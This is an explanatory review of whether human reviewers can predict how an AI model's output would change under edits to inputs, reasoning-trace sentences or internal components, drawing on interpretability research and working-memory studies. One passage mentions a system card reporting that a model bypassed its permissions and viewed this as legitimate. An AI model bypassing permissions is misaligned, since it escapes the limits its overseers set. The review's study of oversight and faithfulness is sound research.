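# How well human reviewers can judge what-if questions about an AI model's computation

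## What a what-if judgement about a model is

A what-if judgement about an AI model is a prediction of how the model's output, or a later step of its computation, would differ if someone changed one stated thing and nothing else. Much of the literature calls it a counterfactual judgement. The reviewer who makes the judgement is usually a person and sometimes another AI system. An intervention is actually making the change and recording what the model does. The judgement is right if it matches that result.

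Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. An automatic training process sets them, and few have a meaning that a person could state. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are called activations. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program can generate whole passages by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the network again.

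Many recent language models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) point out in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* that these traces contain plans, expressions of doubt and apparent realisations as well as logical steps. Every new token depends on the text so far, so a sentence in the trace can affect the answer. Whether a given sentence did affect it is a what-if question.

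A much smaller model makes these ideas easier to handle. Suppose a lender uses a program with three rules:

- Payment rule: output "refuse" if the applicant missed three or more payments in the past year.
- Debt rule: output "refuse" if the applicant's debts exceed half of their yearly income.
- Approval rule: output "approve" if neither of the other rules applies.

Dana missed four payments and owes 30,000 on an income of 40,000. The program outputs "refuse".

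### What one can change

The simplest thing to change is the input. The reviewer sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version. If Dana had missed no payments, the program would still output "refuse" because of her debts, and anyone can confirm this by running it on the edited application. With a language model, the edit goes into the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function adds `min` to a random whole number from 0 up to `max` minus 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance 2 to 9. The what-if question was whether neutral parameter names would prevent the error. When the researchers' pipeline renamed `max`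 and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

One can also change a written step. Here the reviewer sees the question and the reasoning trace up to some point, and predicts whether a later step, or the answer, would differ without one of the earlier sentences. Levy and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. *Thought Anchors* (2025) gives a reason for that choice: single tokens are less coherent than sentences, while paragraphs are more likely to run several steps together. To get the true answer, Levy and colleagues delete one earlier sentence, keep all the others, and have the model write the target sentence afresh. Write $T$ for the target sentence as it stands and $T_{-c}$ for the version that the model produces once an earlier sentence $c$ is gone. Their test is then

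$$c \text{ influences } T \iff T_{-c} \not\approx T,$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The definition leaves out the sentence directly before the target, since a model that loses its last sentence may simply write that sentence again.

Earlier work made coarser edits. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, put a mistake into one sentence, or reworded the beginning. If the answer stays the same after the cut, the model had probably settled on it before the rest of the trace. If a planted mistake changes the answer, the model is likely not ignoring the trace. Rewording tests whether the phrasing carries information beyond the plain content. These tests were needed because, as Lanham and colleagues observe, reasoning that comes before an answer may not have caused it.

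The information in a deleted sentence can also remain elsewhere. Suppose a language model handled Dana's application and wrote "She missed four payments" in its trace. If that sentence were deleted, the model could still read about the four missed payments on the application form. So a what-if question about a written step can have a different answer from one about the input, even when both seem to concern the same fact.

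Finally, the reviewer may read a description of an internal part of the computation and predict the output with that part disabled or set to another value. In the lender's program this means deleting a rule. In a neural network the usual method is activation patching, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains with a grammatical example. A language model should favour "is" after "The manager" and "are" after "The managers". The experimenter runs the model on the plural, records one component's activation, then runs the model on the singular with that component set to the recorded value. The shift from "is" towards "are" measures how much the component contributes.

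Other possible replacements include the component's average activation over ordinary text and zero. Mueller says researchers generally consider zero unprincipled unless it is the component's resting value. The question "What if this part were off?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the replacement.

### When two causes are each enough

Dana's application fails both the payment rule and the debt rule, so deleting only one of them doesn't change the refusal. The output changes to "approve" only if both are deleted. Someone who tested the rules one at a time would see no effect and might conclude that neither had anything to do with the refusal.

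Philosophers call it overdetermination when one result has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Most interpretability research assumes an account of causal dependence that goes back to David Lewis, in which an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause but not without it. Overdetermination is awkward for this account. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, yet it would be strange to say that neither rock broke it.

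Preemption is closely related. If the lender's program stopped at the first rule that yields a refusal, the debt rule would never run in Dana's case, but it would take over if someone deleted the payment rule. Researchers have documented this in language models, where backup components make up for a part that an experimenter has disabled. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet confirmed simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that parallel causes there generally add up, so each has some measurable effect. The lender's program is thus a pure case of overdetermination. In a large network, we should more often expect a weaker version, where removing one part makes it look less important than it is.

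The direct remedy is to test combinations of parts, but $n$ parts have $2^n - 1$ combinations, and Mueller considers testing them all intractable. He also recommends inserting a cause where it was absent. For example, if an applicant with low debts and a clean record is given four missed payments, the output changes from "approve" to "refuse". This shows that missed payments are enough for a refusal, which no single deletion in Dana's case could have shown. Reasoning traces pose a similar problem, because a model may restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the trace.

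### Why "because" implies a what-if

Suppose the lender writes to Dana that the model rejected her application because she missed four payments. She will naturally take this to mean that she would have got the loan with a clean record. So she pays on time for a year, applies again with the same debts, and is rejected again. The rule cited in the letter did apply to her, but the what-if claim she drew from it was false.

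Explanations of AI behaviour can lead readers to the same inference. System cards, in which developers report on a model's testing, sometimes contain statements like "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In a blog post about their experiments, Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a statement is reassuring only because it suggests the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not viewed this as legitimate. Ideally, they write, an intervention should check such claims, though it is often difficult to design one that isolates the supposed cause.

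People overseeing a model rely on what-if claims because tests cover so few cases. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that explanations are needed when people can't fully specify a problem. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down everything that fairness in lending requires. A correct explanation of why the model did one thing lets a reviewer draw some conclusions about untested cases.

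Individual decisions raise the same need. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence attorney whose client has received a machine-made risk score. The attorney may want to check the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if the client's details were slightly different. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses European rules under which people could contest algorithmic decisions, and argues that an explanation helps them do so only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false.

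### Simulatability and faithfulness

The term simulatability comes from this literature on explanations. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. He doesn't specify what counts as reasonable, but notes that the limits of human cognition bound it. A model's type alone therefore doesn't make it simulatable, since a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test, people receive an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Simulatability can then be measured by how accurately a reviewer works out a model's output on a given input. The lender's program scores well because it takes only two comparisons.

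Counterfactual simulatability is how accurately a reviewer who has seen one case, usually with an explanation, can predict the model's output on a changed case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The paper defines precision as the share of changed inputs on which the reader's inference matches the model's output, counting only inputs where the explanation supports an inference.

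A reader of Dana's letter correctly predicts "refuse" for an applicant with five missed payments and few debts, but wrongly predicts "approve" for one with no missed payments and the same debts as Dana. Precision over these two cases is one half.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and its explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. Dana's letter is partly faithful in this sense because it reports one of the two rules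 that applied.

Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human does the predicting. Their example of the gap between the two is a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful but almost useless to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human performance to judge faithfulness at all, because an explanation can improve people's performance even if it has nothing to do with how the model works. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) likewise describes simulatability as a shift from internal faithfulness to practical usefulness.

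The lender's program is a reason to keep them apart. A reviewer who believed that the program looks only at debts would predict every output correctly as long as all applicants with missed payments also had heavy debts. The reviewer's mistake would show only on an applicant for whom the two rules give different outputs.

### Predicting a change and finding one

A what-if question can specify a change and ask for its result, as in "Would Dana get the loan if she had missed no payments?" It can also ask the reviewer to find a change that would produce a desired result, as in "What would have to be different for Dana to get the loan?" Doshi-Velez and Kim used the name "counterfactual simulation" for the second kind of task. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the name but had people predict the model's output on inputs the researchers had already edited, because this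 scales better than collecting creative answers. Later studies of counterfactual simulatability mostly use Hase and Bansal's version.

Finding a change that alters a model's decision can be much harder than predicting what a given change will do. No single change to Dana's payments, debts or income gets her approved, so a reviewer who tries them one at a time won't find a way to get her approved, even if they predict each result correctly. Karvonen and colleagues give the two jobs to different AI agents. An investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments to discover what drives a behaviour, while a predictor receives one proposed edit and estimates the probability that it matters. A person overseeing a model often needs to do the investigator's job, and doing well at the predictor's job is weak evidence that they can.

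### When the same input gives different outputs

Unlike the lender's program, which always gives the same output for the same application, a language model's output normally varies for the same input, because software picks each token at random using the model's probabilities. "Would the output change?" is therefore a question about whether an output would occur more or less often.

Levy and colleagues remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so only the deleted sentence can account for a difference. However, the result describes only one path the model's reasoning could take. Macar and colleagues argue that one trace is inadequate for causal claims, since the same prompt can lead to many. They keep the randomness, generate 100 continuations for each sentence they study, and compare the distribution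 of outcomes with and without that sentence.

Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses per prompt. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between. The wide gap is sensible because a rate near one half, estimated from 30 responses, has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13. In Gemma's case, renaming the parameters shifted the rate by 83 points, well above the 50-point threshold.

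But thresholds do not get rid of overdetermination. A language model might refuse Dana in 96% of runs, in 90% if her payment record is clean, in 88% if her debts are low, and in 5% if both are true. By the 15-point rule, neither edit matters alone, although together they reverse the decision.

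## How much a person can track at once

A reviewer who considers Dana's payments and debts one at a time will miss that changing both reverses the decision. Holding two facts in mind at once is easy, but most computations involve far more than two. Psychologists have measured how many a person can manage, and their figures differ partly because they tested different tasks, such as remembering a list of numbers, working out how the numbers affect one another, or following a process from step to step.

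### Chunks in working memory

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines items while thinking. Someone adding 47 and 38 in their head uses it to keep the 5 and the carried 1 while they add the tens. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) gives the best-known estimate of its size, summarising evidence that people can remember about seven chunks.

A chunk is one or more items that a person holds in mind as a single unit. The letters c, a and t are three chunks to someone who doesn't know the word and one to someone who does. Chunks can carry very different amounts of information. A word picked from 32 equally likely words carries five bits and a word picked from two carries one, but each is one chunk. People can therefore hold more information by recoding small items into larger ones.

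Cowan (2001) later lowered the estimate to about four chunks in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, and his later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compared a four-unit model with a seven-unit one in five experiments, and wrote in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* that researchers still debate how to assess the limit.

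For a reviewer, what counts as a chunk may matter more than whether the limit is four or seven. Someone who knows the lender's program can hold "fails the debt rule" as one item. But a person needs experience with a grouping before it works as a chunk, and few of a neural network's weights have a meaning that would suggest a grouping.

### Variables that must be considered together

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that the difficulty of reasoning should be measured by relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together to draw one inference, rather than by the number of stored items. In their example of choosing a restaurant, if the choice depends only on how much money you have, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much your money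 matters, there are three. If hunger changes how money and the occasion combine, there are four.

A task can be long without being complex in this sense. Counting peas takes many steps, but each is trivial. By contrast, Halford and colleagues quote a short puzzle that most people find maddening: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. The parts of the first clause mean little until you relate them to each other.

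How much a person must track at once depends on how far they can break the relation down without losing information. The lender's program has four variables: missed payments, debts, income and the decision. But a reviewer can check the payment rule by itself, note the result, compare debts with income, and then combine the two results. No step involves more than three variables. The restaurant choice doesn't split up this way, because the effect of money depends on the other two factors.

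Halford and colleagues estimated from studies of chunks and other evidence that people can process about four related variables at once. They call this a soft limit because estimates vary between studies. Part of their evidence was a survey asking 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction, in which one variable's effect depends on others, that they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

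Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but a later experiment measured performance. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with the type of data used. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic, and participants had to complete a verbal description to match it. In a two-way problem, for instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and participants had to work out whether that preference was stronger for carrot cake or chocolate cake. A three-way problem added a variable that changed this difference, and the hardest problems had five variables.

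More complex problems usually also contain more material. To separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the amount of material, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that also had eight bars in total and a similar amount of text. They chose interactions because readers can't interpret the variables one by one, which limits how far they can split the problem up.

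Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. They also became less confident as complexity rose, so they had some sense that they were failing. According to the press report *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), participants said things like "I kept losing information" after the four-way and five-way problems.

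The researchers concluded that people can track about four variables at most. The 1998 paper counted the outcome as a variable, but they did not. By the older count, a four-way interaction has five variables: four factors and the height of the bars. The 2005 descriptions also encouraged people to treat the difference between two bars as a single thing, which may have left them with one fewer variable to track. For both reasons, four is only an approximate limit.

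People who can't represent all of a problem often solve an easier one. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three factors and then analysing only two at a time. Most of the conclusions will be right, but the analysis will miss any effect that depends on all three. In University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that overloaded workers may simplify in the same way and make a wrong decision. *“Just in Time” World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that people leave irrelevant details out of their mental simulations, because simulating a complex environment in full exceeds human capacity. A reviewer may leave out a detail that was irrelevant to what the model did but becomes decisive once something changes, as with Dana's debts.

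### Following a process in the mind

Unlike a bar graph, a computation goes through a series of states. The experiments closest to simulating a computation in one's head use moving objects and short computer programs.

People can watch a handful of moving objects at once. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, tested how many people can follow when the objects are only imagined. According to Harvard University (2025), some online participants saw an animated ball bounce as if on a racquetball court and then vanish, while others saw two balls bounce at quite different rhythms before both vanished. Participants then had to imagine the motion continuing up to a set point. The researchers ran nine experiments with 313 people in total and registered their plans in advance.

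When people imagined the motion of one ball, their estimates agreed well with where it would really have gone. Their responses changed substantially with two balls. *The capacity limits of tracking in the imagination*, an earlier version of the work that covers seven of the experiments and 241 people, compared the responses with two computational models. A serial model, which moves only one ball at a time, fitted the two-ball responses better than a parallel model, which moves both at once. So people seem to imagine the motion of only one object at a time, even though they can see several moving at once.

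Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, studied people working out a program's output by following it line by line. Participants could already read simple Python programs and were not allowed to use pen and paper. In a preliminary memory test, 15 people saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each and then had to give the value for each name. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the names were letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference that could easily be chance. Individuals varied widely, and five of the 15 averaged nine or more in both versions. The researchers had expected an average of five, and suggest that people did better because no distracting task came between seeing the pairs and recalling them.

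In the main tracing test, participants worked through 11-line programs. Each line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and disappeared once the participant had entered its value. A trial ended at the first wrong answer. The analysis covered 14 people, who did ten trials each and reached line 7.9 on average.

Of the 101 errors, 53 were consistent with mixing up two variables, such as using the value of `t` where the program said `b`. The researchers classed the other 48 as miscalculations. These came earlier, at a median of line 3.5, compared with line 7 for the mix-ups. By line 7, the participants had six values to keep track of, and many of their mistakes came from attaching a remembered value to the wrong name.

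### Why a what-if adds to the load

A what-if question requires two versions of the same process. Take three lines like those in the tracing experiment:

```
x = 3 + 4
t = x - 1
b = x + t
```

`x` is 7, `t` is 6 and `b` is 13. If the first line were `x = 3 + 2`, `x` would be 5, `t` would be 4 and `b` would be 9. A reviewer who wants to say what changed has to remember six values instead of three, along with the variable and version each belongs to. If they use the new `x` with the old `t`, they get 11 for `b`, which is wrong in both versions.

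Research on memory suggests that this kind of mistake should be common. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember word lists of different lengths, then tested them on a randomly chosen word. Errors increased with list length, mainly because people gave another word from the same list. They very rarely gave a word that was not on it. Oberauer concludes that limited capacity affects the temporary links between items more than memory for the items themselves. In a what-if judgement, every variable the change affects has two values with the same name, so the links are especially easy to confuse.

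If the model's original output is on record, a reviewer can keep track of less at once by tracing only the altered computation and comparing the two outputs at the end. This means recomputing everything, including the parts that the change doesn't affect. Reusing values from the original computation saves work, but the reviewer then has to judge correctly which ones are still valid.

Chunking also helps less with what-if questions than with ordinary ones. Halford and colleagues point out that a person who holds several variables as one chunk temporarily loses access to the relations among them. In their example, you can think of 60 km/h as a single quantity, but to say how speed varies with distance and time you have to consider all three again. Likewise, a reviewer can explain the refusal with the chunk "Dana fails the debt rule", but to work out what would happen if her income rose to 70,000,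 they need her debts of 30,000 and the one-half threshold again. They can then see that she would pass.

None of these studies tested reviewers of AI models. Participants in the tracing experiment also didn't have to follow two versions of one program, so the idea that a what-if question adds load is inferred from how people confuse values within a single version. That inference seems safe for someone working in their head, but reviewers rarely have to work that way.

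### What paper, diagrams and time can do

A reviewer can write down intermediate values, draw a diagram of how they depend on each other, and spend a week on the task. A sheet with one column for the actual values and another for the altered ones would prevent much of the confusion just described. Crichton and colleagues say that many of their experiments would have been significantly different with pen and paper.

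The form of the written material matters too. Two displays can contain the same information but differ in how easily people can draw conclusions from them, a distinction that Larkin and Simon drew in 1987 and that Peebles and Ali build on in *Expert Interpretation of Bar and Line Graphs*. Having the material in view is also not enough by itself. In another of Crichton and colleagues' experiments, participants could return to any line of a program by moving the mouse over it. Those who began at the final line and looked up earlier values as needed went back to each line 1.37 more times on average than those who worked from the top. The researchers take this as a sign that the participants who began at the end kept losing track of where they were.

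Someone who knows the right procedure and writes down every intermediate result can solve a problem that nobody could take in at once. Participants in the 2005 experiment failed on five-way interactions even with the graphs in front of them, but the graphs gave them only the data and no intermediate results, so their failure doesn't show that paper can't help with relational complexity. With five two-valued variables there are 32 bars. To find the size of the five-way interaction, one can subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving two numbers and a result.

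Halford and colleagues use the term "segmentation" for breaking a task into steps small enough to do one after another. They add that planning the steps requires understanding how the parts of the task are related. A person without that understanding has to be taught the procedure. For a neural network the procedure already exists, because anyone could in principle carry out its arithmetic by hand. So with enough paper and time, limits on working memory don't make any what-if judgement about a network impossible, but the reviewer still has to get a great many steps right.

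### Errors over many inferences

Suppose a judgement takes $n$ inferences. The reviewer gets each one wrong with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and any single error spoils the result. The probability of getting one inference right is $1-p$, and of getting two right $(1-p)^2$. For all of them it is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = (1-p)^n.$$

To find where this falls to one half, set it equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and take logarithms:

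$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.69}{p} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

With a 1% error rate per inference, the reviewer's chance of success falls to one half after about 69 inferences and to 37% after 100. With a 5% error rate, it falls to one half after about 14.

| Error per inference | Success falls to half at | Success over 10 | Success over 100 | Success over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
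| 5% | 14 inferences | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 69 inferences | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 inferences | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A person who makes an error in 1% of subtractions would get all 31 subtractions for the five-way interaction right 73% of the time. At a 5% error rate, that would fall to 20%.

The tracing experiment gives a rough estimate of $p$ for people working without paper. If all 14 participants completed their ten trials, 101 of the 140 trials ended in an error and 39 reached the end of the program. That is 28% success over 11 lines, or an error rate of about 11% per line. At a constant 11%, however, people would have stopped near line 7 on average, about a line earlier than they did. Errors therefore became more frequent as the trials went on, as one would expect if each additional value makes the others harder to keep apart. Writing the values down should remove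 most of that increase, though the experiment did not test this. The experiments in the next section address how accuracy changes with the number of operations in actual small models.

The formula underestimates accuracy when an error doesn't change the answer. If a reviewer misreads Dana's four missed payments as five, the payment rule still gives "refuse". A reviewer can also be right by luck. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, and a reviewer who has made an error is equally likely to name either. With 100 inferences and a 1% error rate, the reviewer would follow the computation correctly 37% of the time and be right by luck in half of the remaining 63%, so measured accuracy would be about 68%.

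Checking lowers the error rate per inference from $p$ to $pm$ if it misses a share $m$ of the errors and introduces none. A check that catches 90% of errors reduces a 1% error rate to 0.1%. The chance of getting every inference right then falls to half after 693 inferences instead of 69. Checking lets a reviewer follow a longer computation, but it adds work to each step, and the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of inferences $n$.

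Correlation between errors has two opposite effects. The first is that when mistakes cluster in certain reviewers or certain judgements, more judgements contain no mistakes. If half of all reviewers never make a mistake and the other half make one in 2% of inferences, the average error rate is 1%. The average chance of making 100 inferences without a mistake is then 57%, compared with 37% if every reviewer had a 1% error rate.

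The same clustering makes checking less effective. Suppose a reviewer does every inference twice and resolves every disagreement correctly. At a 1% error rate, two independent attempts will both be wrong at most once in 10,000 inferences, which puts the halfway point at about 6,900. But a reviewer who has misunderstood a rule will probably misapply it again. If half of the errors recur, the remaining error rate is 0.5% and the halfway point is about 138.

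## Experiments with models small enough to work through by hand

If every inference a reviewer makes carries some risk of error, reviewers should do worse on models with more operations, even when they can see the whole model. Three groups of researchers tested people under roughly these conditions in 2018 and 2019. Their models had only a few rules or at most a few dozen sums, so a person could in principle get every answer right.

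### A tree, a regression and a small network

For their 2019 study, Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people with at least a high school education through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person worked with three models of different types. Each model took between two and five numbers as input and produced a yes or no as output. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had really tried.

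The first type was a decision tree, a flow chart that compares one of the numbers with a threshold at each branch. The second was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is at least zero. Participants also put the total through one more formula, which doesn't affect this rule. The third was a tiny neural network made of several such weighted sums. Each unit in its inner layers replaces a negative total with zero and passes the result to the next layer.

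For the regression and the network, participants had a blank for every intermediate result, so they had to remember very little. The instructions suggested using Google's search bar as a calculator for the last formula. After participants gave the model's answer, the researchers changed one input number slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could still see the model and the values they had filled in, but they had no blanks for the new calculations.

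The researchers chose the inputs so that half of the correct answers were yes and the small change reversed half of them. Someone who guessed, or who always repeated the model's original answer, would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Original input right | What-if right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
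| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

On the tree and the regression, people did about as well on the what-if question as on the original input. They did clearly worse only on the network, where their score of 54% correct is hard to distinguish from guessing. Slack and colleagues give a p-value of 0.78 after correcting for the 28 tests they considered. Without the correction it would be about 0.03, so people may have had a slight ability that the study was too small to establish.

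Mistakes on the original answer can't explain all of this. Of the 556 people who got the network's original answer right, 337 (61%) also got the what-if question right. The same figure for the tree is 83%. Some of the 556 were presumably lucky the first time, but many must have had correct intermediate values in front of them and still misjudged the effect of a small change.

In one of the network questions, the inputs were $a = -85$ and $b = -17$, and the network's answer was no. Participants had to say what the answer would be if $a$ were $-89$. The first unit multiplies $a$ by $-2.42$ and adds $0.84$, so its value rises from 206.54 to 216.22. A participant who continued this way would have to recompute most of the 39 results they had filled in before. It is much quicker to check the second layer, where all three units had negative totals that the network had replaced with zeros. One of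 these units has weights of zero, so its total can't change. The other two had totals of about $-221$ and $-85$, and the new value of $a$ lowers both. All three units therefore still output zero, and the answer is still no.

To find this shortcut, a reviewer needs to understand which of the old values still matter. With a decision tree, the reviewer hardly needs to know this, because they can follow the chart again from the top. In a logistic regression, changing one input changes one product, and the total changes by the same amount. Changing the network's input can affect every unit in the first layer and, through them, everything that follows.

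Participants spent much less time on the what-if question than on the original input for all three models. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants reasoned from the change instead of running the whole model again. But the what-if question had no blanks to fill in, so participants had little encouragement to rerun the model, and we can't tell from the study how they would have done with a new sheet to fill in.

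### Counting operations

To compare models of different types, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one particular input. In their example, a tree reaches its answer after 5 branchings for the input $a = -80$, $b = 200$, and after 10 for $a = -64$, $b = 115$. Each branching takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has come to an end, and making the comparison. The end of the path takes two more. So for a path with $d$ branchings,

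$$\text{operations} = 3d + 2,$$

which gives 17 for the first input and 32 for the second. The same tree is almost twice as much work for one input as for the other, which a measure of the tree's overall size would miss.

People took longer as the number of operations went up, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. For trees, accuracy fell clearly as the operation count rose, both on the original input and on the what-if question. There was no clear trend within regressions or within neural networks. The lack of a trend is weak evidence against an effect, because the count for a regression or a network is the same for every input, so the four datasets gave at most four different counts for each type. The counts for regressions and networks also didn't overlap, so nobody can tell from these data whether the networks were harder because they needed more operations or because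 they were networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but say that this needs further work.

Careless slips in arithmetic don't seem to explain the results either. Suppose everyone who went wrong was equally likely to answer yes or no. A score of 64% on the regression then means that only 27% of people did the calculation correctly, and a score of 60% on the network means that 20% did. The largest regression had 8 results to fill in, so if all the failures were independent slips, people would have made one in at least 15% of these steps. On a network with 39 results, the rate would be about 4%. The same people were doing the same kind of sums in both cases, so they should have slipped about equally often. It is more likely that a large group never understood the procedure, which Slack and colleagues also consider possible, and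 rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't correct that.

### Rule sets

A second group of experiments used models made only of rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, February 2018) reports on experiments with 600 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger version that most of the same team ran with 900 people between July and December 2018.

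The rules concerned imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the recipe setting, a rule might say that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. In the clinical setting, rules of the same form linked symptoms to types of medicine. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand and varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's conclusion, the number of recurring concepts (explained below) and how often the relevant conditions appeared.

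The 2018 participants only had to verify whether a suggestion agreed with the rules. The later experiments added two tasks. In the simulation task, people had to give a recommendation that followed from the rules. In the what-if task, they saw a suggested medicine or meal and had to say whether its suitability would change if one observation were different, such as the patient being anxious instead of hoarse.

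What-if questions were the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer on them than on simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and rated them as more difficult. People also answered them less accurately in all six experiments, though in one experiment the differences in time and accuracy were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The regressions express accuracy in odds. If 90% of people had answered a simulation question correctly, the estimated effects imply that 62% to 86% would answer the matching what-if question correctly.

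The gap in understanding is probably wider than the gap in scores. A what-if question had two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time, while the simulation question had several boxes to tick. Verification questions also had two possible answers, and people did better on those than on simulation.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report of the same experiments, helps to explain the extra time. The changed observation always made a different rule apply, so participants had to apply one rule to the original case and another to the changed case, then compare the results. Slack and colleagues' participants had already worked out the original case before they were asked the what-if question, which may be why their what-if answers were the quicker ones.

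Lage and colleagues propose that future studies could use simulation questions alone, because the same features of a rule set slowed people down in every task and simulation takes fewer resources to test. That may be reasonable for comparing rule sets. But in the study by Slack and colleagues, simulation scores gave no good evidence that regressions are easier than networks. The difference became clear only on the what-if question, so simulation questions alone would have misled them.

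### Length, repetition and named concepts

The table gives the estimated effect of each feature on response time, in seconds. The first number is for recipes and the second for the clinical setting.

| Change to the rule set | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
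| One more recurring concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Giving the recurring concepts names | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |

In the 2019 experiments, going from 2 lines to 10 added about 8 or 9 seconds. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and table disagree about which one. Repetition had no reliable effect. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of rule sets have worked hard to avoid overlap between rules, but overlap may matter less than they assumed.

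None of these features had a reliable effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy in the clinical setting fell slightly as rule sets got longer and rose slightly as they gained more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully.

The last row of the table covers recurring concepts, which are combinations of conditions that appear in several rules. The researchers either wrote out the combination each time or defined it once and used its name in the rules. In one 2018 example, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", and later rules refer only to "windy". People were slower with the names, by 12 to 15 seconds in the first version and 8 to 13 in the second. This surprised both teams, who had expected names to save time because a person can then hold one chunk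 in mind instead of several conditions.

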